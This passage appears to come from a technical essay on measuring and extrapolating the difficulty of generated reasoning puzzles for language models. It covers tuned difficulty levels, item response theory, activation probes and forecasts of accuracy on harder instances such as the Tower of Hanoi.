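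Tuning can only work if the settings affect difficulty. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a similar loop for a shooting game, with a program playing each level in place of a person. Raising the enemies' rate of fire and adding waves stopped making the game harder at about 0.27 on the difficulty scale, compared with 0.57 for the standard level. Weak enemies left the screen quickly and rarely came near the player's ship. Replacing them with enemies that aimed and stayed longer raised the difficulty.

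Other designers use "calibrated" differently. In their paper on the Reasoning Core generators, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) use it to mean that every generator runs in a practical amount of time up to level 5. *ClassicLogic* (2026) uses it for checking its levels with a solver restricted to certain strategies.

### Shorter problems that are harder

Choi and colleagues chose an obvious measure of size for each type of puzzle, such as the dimensions of the grid or the length of the text. From Easy to Hard, size grew in 8 of the 15 types, stayed fixed or changed unevenly in 5, and shrank in 2. These counts depend on which measure is used. Yacht Dice counts as fixed because every game has twelve rounds, but the Easy questions ask about the scores of two rounds and the Hard ones about eight.

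In the kinship puzzles, the model reads a conversation about a family photo and must follow a chain of relations to pick the right Korean term from 26 options. Gemini's accuracy falls from 77% at Easy to 31% at Hard, even though the chain shortens from 4 or 5 links to 2 or 3. The number of irrelevant remarks rises from 15 to 112, and the Hard level has more close relatives whose terms are easy to confuse, such as a father's older brother and his younger brother.

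Because all three settings changed together, the results don't show which one made the puzzles harder. The settings also affected models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% at Easy, 54% at Medium and 77% at Hard. The 18-point gain from Easy to Hard is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, although a few large reversals are likely to occur by chance among 300 combinations of model and task. Shorter chains may have helped Opus more than the extra remarks hurt it. A direct test would cover all eight combinations of chain length (short or long), number of remarks (few or many) and type of terms (distinct or easily confused).

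The English cipher puzzles also get shorter as they get harder. At Easy, the answer has 20 to 24 letters and the text uses a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword. With the keyword CAB, for example, DOG becomes FOH, because C shifts a letter by two places, A by none and B by one. At Hard, the answer has only 6 to 10 letters, but a second layer of encryption rearranges the letters, and the rule for finding the keyword is different.

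Gemini's accuracy fell from 75% to 23%. If its only errors were independent slips on single letters, 75% accuracy on 22-letter texts would imply about 90% on 8-letter texts. The other changes must therefore have lowered accuracy far more than the shorter text raised it, but the results again don't separate the effect of the second layer from that of the new keyword rule.

A level can be harder on average than the one below it without containing a harder type of problem. In the Time puzzles, some questions require working out a day's place in a traditional 60-day cycle, and their share rises from 34% to 60% to 91% across the three levels. A model that solved 15% of these and all the other questions would score 71%, 49% and 23%. Gemini's actual scores were similar, at 77%, 54% and 19%. The three levels may therefore be little more than different mixtures of two kinds of question, one easy for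 Gemini and the other hard.

### Whether the order carries over

Choi and colleagues tested 15 other models and excluded three that solved less than 3% of the benchmark. For the remaining 12, accuracy fell from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task, or 85%. Counting ties raises this to 94%, but some ties are not evidence about the levels, since three of the models solved no Korean cipher puzzles. The order clearly holds for most models, but it is fairly easy to preserve because the levels were tuned so that Gemini's accuracy on Easy and Hard differed by about 50 points.

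The group also retuned four tasks twice, once with Qwen3.5-27B as the reference model and once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In seven of the eight sets of levels, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek all scored highest on Easy and lowest on Hard. The exception was the Korean cipher tuned to DeepSeek, where Qwen scored 11%, 18% and 0% from Easy to Hard.

One of the seven successes is less impressive than it looks. Qwen had solved none of the original Korean cipher puzzles, so the group mixed in puzzles that only required reversing the text, and Qwen solved 92% to 98% of those. These trivial puzzles made up 80% of the Easy level, 54% of Medium and 27% of Hard, and Qwen's scores followed those shares almost exactly, at 75%, 53% and 25%.

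To test whether new instances would be equally hard, Choi and colleagues generated 50 for each of 24 levels. The levels kept their order of difficulty in all eight tasks, and Gemini's accuracy stayed within the target range at 20 of the 24. With samples of 50, only about 21 levels would be expected to fall within range even if Gemini's true accuracy were exactly on target at every level, so the four misses are not evidence that the settings had stopped working.

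### One order, different gaps

Choi and colleagues say that the tuning puts different puzzles on a common scale of difficulty. This holds for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 51% of the kinship puzzles and 51% of the English ciphers, averaged over the three levels. But the ciphers were much easier for GPT-5.5, which solved 95% of them and 46% of the kinship puzzles.

The gaps in accuracy between one task's levels can also differ greatly from model to model. The table gives accuracy on the English cipher levels tuned to DeepSeek.

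| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reference) | 82% | 55% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 15% | 14% |

The order of difficulty is the same for all three models. But Medium is roughly midway between Easy and Hard for DeepSeek, and nearly as difficult as Hard for Gemini and Qwen. So even if a new model solves Easy, it is hard to predict how it will do on Medium.

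### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method developed for human exams, tries to build a common scale by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied its simplest version to 25 benchmarks. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

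1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

Sun and colleagues prefer this to a plain failure rate because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are. That matters when different models attempt different questions. But if every model attempts every question equally often, this version of the formula gives the same difficulty to any two questions with the same number of correct answers, whichever models gave them. It then ranks the questions in the same order as the failure rate would and changes only the spacing between them.

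The formula also assumes that the difficulty gap between two questions is the same for every model when measured in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The cipher results above don't fit this assumption well. From Easy to Medium, the log-odds fall by 1.3 for DeepSeek and by 3.1 for Gemini, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Variation within a level could explain some of the mismatch, but a single number per level does not describe both models accurately.

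The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. In versions where questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, the unit size is arbitrary too. *BRIDGE* (2026) therefore ties the scale to the time people need for a task. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links the scales for different languages through anchor items, questions whose difficulty ranking barely changes between languages.

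Reliable estimates require many different models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from a large human sample. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 open models into two random halves and found that the halves' difficulty estimates for 14,042 exam questions correlated at 0.99. The estimates are therefore very stable within this population, but the models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so different questions might be hard for a new kind of model.

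### Predicting failure before the model answers

Researchers can also estimate difficulty for one model and one question at a time. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations (the numbers a network computes internally) after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict how often the model would succeed.

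One of their datasets has about 4,000 competition mathematics problems, each with a difficulty score calculated from secondary-school students' results. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty for gpt-oss-20b. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Prediction based on | Difficulty for students | Model's success, low effort | Model's success, high effort |
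|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.84 (low effort) | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Words in the question | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The activations predicted difficulty for students better than difficulty for the model itself, but much of the information about what students find hard is already in the question's wording. Length was a weak predictor in every column.

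Predicting the model's success became harder as it reasoned more. On three other sets of mathematics problems, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the chance that the probe scored a solved problem above a failed one dropped from 78% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex probe still reached 76%, so some of the information was present but could not be extracted by a weighted sum. The fall in the correlations may also be partly statistical, because each success rate for gpt-oss-20b came from only five attempts, and more questions tie at five out of five as a model improves.

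A probe could help sort questions by difficulty within a level, which a generator setting cannot do. But to train one, testers need access to the model's activations and a record of which questions it got right and wrong. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about difficulty, not what makes a question difficult.

### The shortest reasoning that suffices

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define difficulty in *Thinking Past the Answer* as the least reasoning a model needs to reach the right answer. They split a model's written reasoning into steps at line breaks, cut it off after each step and made the model answer immediately. The difficulty is 4 if the first correct answer comes after step 4 of 18, and 0 if the model can answer correctly with no reasoning.

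The experiments mainly tested models that reason about images. For problems the models solved, the difficulty was often 0, even though the full reasoning was much longer. Some models reached the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, stopping R1-VL at its first correct answer would have raised its accuracy by 23.3 points, but doing so requires already knowing the answer.

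Unlike a count of thinking tokens, this measure excludes reasoning that the model didn't need. But it gives the model many chances to guess. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses would include a correct one 94% of the time. Successive answers from one line of reasoning are far from independent, so that figure overstates the problem. The measure also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, and another attempt might reach the right answer sooner. If no cut-off point gives the right answer, the difficulty is undefined, so the measure can't rank problems that a model never solves.

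Both this measure and the probes were tested on existing question sets, so it is unclear how well either would track a puzzle generator's settings.

### Levels that make no claim about difficulty

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) describe the fifteen levels in *ArgGYM* as representing "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". ArgGYM has twelve tasks and generates problems about arguments whose conclusions new evidence can overturn. Higher levels can have longer chains of support, more attacks on a claim or more irrelevant material, depending on the task.

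Accuracy still fell between the first five levels and the last five, from 88.1% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 45.2% to 16.0% for gpt-oss-120b, both at high reasoning effort. After Deveci and colleagues adjusted for the structure of each problem, the level number had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. We would expect this if the levels affect accuracy only through the structures they produce. Several structural features change together, as in NOLLI, so we can't tell from the level number alone which one matters. In the task of judging whether claims stand, wrong answers were associated with longer chains of support, but not with the number of claims to judge.

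### The charge of circularity

Difficulty levels defined by a reference model's accuracy cannot explain that same model's accuracy. If a puzzle is Hard because Gemini solves about 25% of such puzzles, calling it Hard does not explain why Gemini fails the other 75%.

The label is a prediction for any other model, and for the reference model on new instances. It can be wrong, as it was for Opus on the kinship puzzles. Correct predictions for other models show that some of the same things are difficult for more than one model, but they don't explain what makes the puzzles hard.

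Defining difficulty by structure can be circular too. *4OPS* (Zeytuncu, 2026) defines the difficulty of puzzles in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target as the smallest number of operations needed. In a set of over 3.4 million puzzles, the number of inputs used in a shortest solution completely determined difficulty. Each operation turns two numbers into one, so combining k inputs always takes k − 1 operations. The result therefore follows from the definition and does not show which puzzles are hard for people or models.

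An explanation of what makes a task hard has to connect accuracy to something measurable without the model's score, such as the number of cipher layers, solver conflicts or the compressibility of a solution. Tuned levels can help find that connection. Medium is a good starting point for changing one setting at a time because accuracy there is 50%, which leaves room for it to rise or fall.

### When models outgrow the reference

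By the time Choi and colleagues published their results, several models already scored well above Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 52.3% over all tasks. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.6%.

Difficulty levels become less useful as models improve. If a reference model scores 75%, 50% and 25% on three levels, item response theory places their difficulties 1.1 units apart. A model two units more able than the reference would score about 96%, 88% and 71%, and one five units more able would score at least 98% on all three. GPT-5.5 already solves 95% or 96% of the English ciphers at every level, so the second cipher layer does not visibly lower its accuracy. It still solves only 33% of the Hard kinship puzzles, so the levels are losing their usefulness faster in some tasks than in others.

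Retuning the generators to a stronger model would restore the spread, but "Hard" would then mean something different. Choi and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed within each version of NOLLI and would treat retuned levels as a new version. Without separate versions, someone comparing 40% on the old Hard level with 40% on the new one could miss a large improvement. To link the versions, testers could run the same group of models on both, or carry over some old puzzles as anchor items. The anchors would have to be suitably difficult for both generations of models, because puzzles that every new model solves don't help measure the difference between the two scales.

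## Extrapolating to harder instances

When models solve nearly everything at a generator's current settings, testers can raise the settings, and it helps to predict how accuracy will change. Researchers also make a forecast when they see accuracy fall on medium-sized puzzles and conclude that a model could never solve large ones. Both forecasts assume that a trend continues past the tested range. Whether they hold depends on which curve researchers fit, what they plot accuracy against, and whether the model keeps working in the same way.

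### A forecast for twelve disks

Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and that one wrong move ruins the answer. Its accuracy is 99.3% at three disks, 98.5% at four and 96.9% at five. A tester who knows these three values exactly, but not the rule behind them, wants to predict accuracy at twelve disks.

A common choice is a logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line. Here the log-odds are 4.96, 4.19 and 3.46 for three, four and five disks, a drop of about 0.75 per disk. Continuing the line to twelve disks gives about −1.8, or an accuracy of 14%. The true accuracy is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵, or 1.7%.

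| Disks | True accuracy | Logistic curve in disks | Logistic curve in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.9% | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| 7 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 76.9% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 61.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 42.6% | under 0.1% |
| 11 | 12.9% | 26.0% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 14.2% | under 0.1% |

The forecast based on the number of disks is very accurate up to nine disks, then becomes very inaccurate. The true log-odds fall by 0.73 from four disks to five, but by 2.2 from eleven to twelve.

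Measuring difficulty in moves instead of disks does not by itself improve the extrapolation. The last column shows a logistic curve fitted to the same three scores at 7, 15 and 31 moves, and its prediction is 80 points too low at seven disks. While failures are rare, the odds of success are roughly 1,000 divided by the number of moves, so the log-odds fall linearly with the logarithm of the number of moves. The number of disks is close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of moves, which is why the first curve stayed accurate over such a long range.

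The forecast improves when the tester also changes the curve, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of accuracy. The three logarithms are −0.0070, −0.0150 and −0.0310, and dividing each by its number of moves gives −0.0010. Multiplying by 4,095 moves gives −4.1, and e^(−4.1) is 1.7%. This forecast is exact because it uses the rule that generated the scores, which the tester would have to guess with a real model.

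### When slips are not independent

Models with very similar scores on small puzzles can score very differently on large ones. Suppose the model gets 2 moves in 10,000 wrong in half of its attempts and 18 in 10,000 wrong in the other half. The average is still one in 1,000, and accuracy at five disks is 97.0%, almost the same as before. But accuracy at twelve disks is 22%, far above the second forecast of 1.7%, because the reliable half of the attempts succeed 44% of the time.

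An extrapolation that assumes independent errors can also be far too high. Raju and Netrapalli's formula for correlated errors, with two error directions and its noise rate set to give 96.9% accuracy at five disks, predicts about 5% at eight disks, where independent errors would give 77%. At three and four disks, the formula predicts practically 100%, while independent errors would give 99.3% and 98.5%. A tester would need hundreds of attempts to detect differences that small.

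*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* provides direct evidence that slip rates change during a task. In its main experiment, the prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

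The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse models without reasoning did at turn 100, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected. This effect matters little if the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. But smaller models also became less accurate by turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, so a forecast that assumes a constant slip rate would be too high.

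Self-correction does not harm the forecast if it is equally effective at every size, since the measured slip rate already includes it. Suppose that a model slips on 1% of moves and repairs 90% of the slips, leaving one error per 1,000 moves. If it stops checking its work on longer puzzles, it solves 8% of eight-disk puzzles instead of 77%. If it checks longer puzzles more carefully and repairs 99% of slips, it solves 66% of twelve-disk puzzles instead of 1.7%. A drop in checking on longer puzzles is plausible, since irrelevant text before a problem made several reasoning models check their work less.

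When a model writes code instead of listing the moves, the number of moves becomes irrelevant. At 15 disks, the second forecast puts the chance of a correct answer below one in a trillion, yet when Lawsen asked models for a program, they were nearly always right. If a model has a code tool and starts using it once the list of moves gets long, its accuracy could fall as the number of disks rises to ten, then return to nearly 100% for larger puzzles.

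A model may also change its method without using code. Raju and Netrapalli's formula described most of their results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when the prompt prescribed one procedure and avoided the word "addition". This supports their explanation, although the new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate result. Raju and Netrapalli fitted each curve to all the lengths they tested, so even the good fits don't show that the formula can predict results at new lengths.

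### Cycles, linked settings, guessing and small samples

GPT-5's accuracy on long sums rises and falls in a three-digit cycle, peaking when the number of digits is a multiple of three. A tester who tried only 20, 50 and 80 digits would miss this, because all three numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three, and would probably forecast too low an accuracy for 81 digits. Testing only 30, 60 and 90 digits would make a forecast for 91 too high.

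Odd and even sizes can differ in the same way. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models on four tasks, using only even sizes from 2 to 500. One task was to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, and a string of odd length never is. Their curve for this task therefore can't be used to predict performance on a string of 501 brackets, which a model can reject just by noticing that the length is odd.

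When two settings change together, a forecast based on one of them holds only while they keep changing together. In the Apple study, going from three to four pairs in River Crossing also added a seat to the boat, so the trend up to three pairs described a different puzzle. In the Prolog test, accuracy fell by 29 points over ten levels of depth, but by only 17 when text length stayed the same. Attributing the whole decline to depth would therefore underestimate accuracy on a deep proof in a short text.

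Guessing causes errors in the same direction. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, solves a share e^(−n/50) of the problems at size n, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 91%, 84% and 77% at sizes 10, 20 and 30. An exponential curve that falls toward zero fits these scores to within half a percentage point, but it predicts 20% at size 200, where the true accuracy is 51%. A curve that levels off at the score from guessing, instead of at zero, avoids this error.

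Laber and colleagues fitted exponential curves with a floor of this kind. For adding n numbers between 0 and 100, a single floor for all five models predicted the data better than separate floors. Separate floors worked better for the brackets task, so a model's floor may differ from the score of a random guess. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) predicted the benchmark scores of large models from those of smaller ones, so its curves plotted scores against computing power rather than difficulty. The formula with a guessing term had the lowest error there too.

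When a benchmark gives partial credit, the baseline score can change with the difficulty setting. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models predict what a grid will look like after a number of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.0% of the cells right after 16 steps and 93.1% after 32. Copying the starting grid would have scored 63.0% and 56.6% on the same problems. On a scale where copying gets 0 and a perfect answer gets 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls from 95 to 84, about twice the drop in the raw scores. Copying would score zero if the whole grid had to be right.

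Small samples make all of these problems harder to see. The standard error of a measured accuracy p from N attempts is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With 25 attempts and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 625 attempts. Even a perfect score on 25 attempts is compatible with a true accuracy of 89%.

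Sampling error can make the Tower of Hanoi forecast badly wrong even when the formula is right. With 25 attempts each at three, four and five disks, the model in the example would fail 1.3 times on average. There is a 27% chance that it would never fail. The best estimate of its slip rate would then be zero, and the forecast for twelve disks would be 100%. One failure would lower the forecast to about 4%, and two would lower it to about 0.2%.

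### Checks to run before extrapolating

Testers can first check whether accuracy ever rises with the difficulty setting. They should decide in advance which levels to compare, how many instances to use and how large a rise would count as a reversal. Suppose they test ten levels with 100 instances each, and true accuracy is 50% throughout. If they compare each level with the next and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they will find at least one spurious rise more than a third of the time. Dividing the 5% among the nine comparisons keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but then only a rise of about 18 percentage points counts, so finding no reversal would not rule out smaller ones.

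Even the difference between the easiest and hardest levels can be uncertain for a single model. *EngTrace* (2025) generates engineering problems from templates, and all eleven models scored lower on the advanced templates than on the easy ones. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant for only one model in one test and for four in another. Pooling the models gave clearer evidence about solution length. Each additional step raised the odds of a wrong answer by 21% (95% interval 9% to 33%).

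Some measurements depend on accuracy never rising as problems get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used a binary search to find the longest sum of dictionary entries that a model could complete in one response with at least 80% accuracy. The results were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A binary search tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half the range after each result, so if accuracy rises again at longer lengths, the search can discard the half that contains the real limit.

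An apparent reversal may come from the answer format. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on spatial puzzles at five levels. When models had to write the whole solution at once, some dropped sharply at one level and recovered at the next. The curves became smoother when models acted one step at a time, without the strict format. Testers should therefore count badly formatted answers separately before fitting a curve.

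They should also vary one parameter at a time, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did with nine features of algebra problems. Accuracy fell steeply and steadily with five of them, but not with all of the other four. A few combinations of high values are worth adding, because two parameters can reduce accuracy more together than separately, as often happened in CogniLoad. The test conditions also have to stay fixed. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 4 blocks in Blocks World when it always chose the most probable token, but not until 30 with ordinary sampling.

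The most direct check is to hold back the hardest levels. The tester fits the curve to the easier levels and writes down the forecast and its margin of error before looking at the held-back results. The held-back levels have to be hard enough to reveal a bad forecast. In the Tower of Hanoi example, the logistic curve in disks would pass a test at six to nine disks and still be eight times too high at twelve.

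Harder levels also give better estimates of the slip rate. If slips are independent and occur once per thousand moves, one attempt at ten disks provides about as much information about that rate as 19 attempts at five. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) used, for each model, the levels where that model solved between 30% and 90% of the problems. On the paper's satisfiability problems, Qwen3-14B solved more than 90% at every level, while Llama3-8B solved fewer than 30% at the harder levels. A fixed set of levels would therefore be a poor basis for forecasts about at least one of the two models.

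Rewriting the problems without changing their meaning shows whether a forecast depends on their wording. A tester can rename the disks, shuffle the clauses of a formula or change the story, then run both versions at the lowest and highest tested levels. If the rewrite lowers a model's performance more at the high level than at the low one, part of the original curve depends on familiarity or layout, and testers should not apply the forecast to other versions.

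### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Few researchers seem to have published a forecast of performance on harder generated problems and then tested it. Meyerson and colleagues came close with their million-move Tower of Hanoi. They used the error rate on single moves to choose the number of votes per move, then completed the puzzle without a mistake. One success is limited evidence that a predicted probability of success is accurate. The requests also stayed about the same length throughout the puzzle, which removed one of the main reasons a forecast might fail.

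Other results show how wrong a simple extrapolation would have been. In *Beyond Accuracy*, all seven models scored 100% on problems with 2 to 12 branches, but their accuracy dropped sharply between 15 and 25 branches and was 0% from 30 to 200. Extrapolating from the first range to 30 branches would have overestimated accuracy by 100 percentage points, and testing more problems with up to 12 branches would not have revealed the drop. Similarly, reasoning models solved at least 96% of NLGraph's hard problems, which need very little lookahead. But on the new networks from Rameshkumar and colleagues, o3 solved one problem in ten at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and none with more branches.

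Accuracy does not always drop abruptly as instances get harder. In *PRIME* (2026), average accuracy on a board puzzle fell gradually from 97.7% at size 4 to 79.4% at size 12, and the fitted curve extrapolates to about 63% at size 20. The paper interprets this gradual decline as a sign of genuine reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* similarly argues that an abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching. The shape of the curve alone can't support either conclusion, because in Tower of Hanoi a constant error rate per move produces a sudden drop when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks and a smooth decline when it is plotted against the number of moves. The second paper also defines the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a point unless it is a straight line.

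Forecasts can be too pessimistic for later models. In the same paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others often collapsed on River Crossing from the second level on, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable. GPT-5 Pro also passed every satisfiability level up to the sixth, while most models began to fail at the third. But it collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved, so its success on the other two puzzles would have been a poor guide to this one. Extending the falling curves for long addition in the Google study to 1,000 digits would have suggested almost no correct answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol later solved 19 of 20 such sums.

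Very high accuracy on individual tokens is a weak basis for predicting whether a model will solve harder instances. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks and tested them on twelve, where a solution took over 385,000 tokens. Mamba, one type of network, always had a token accuracy of at least 99.75%, but the share of puzzles it solved varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. If errors are independent, a model needs a token accuracy of about 99.9998% for a 50% chance of a perfect solution. At 99.75% it would almost certainly fail, even though both figures round to 100%.

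Larger comparisons of forecasts and outcomes exist for ordinary benchmarks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) fitted curves to the earlier scores in series of benchmark results and checked them against the later scores. With at least eight to ten data points, the median error was 2 to 3 percentage points. With only five, the worst error was 43 percentage points for one type of curve and 210 for another, which put the second prediction far outside the possible range. Later scores were higher than the first type of curve predicted 43% of the time, so its errors went in both directions.

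Predicting difficulty without any test results is harder still. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks to predict how hard a task would be before any model attempted it. For tasks unlike those used to build the predictor, the correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.225. Predictions of which attempts would succeed could still look good when the difficulty estimates were poor, presumably because knowing which models are strong helps.
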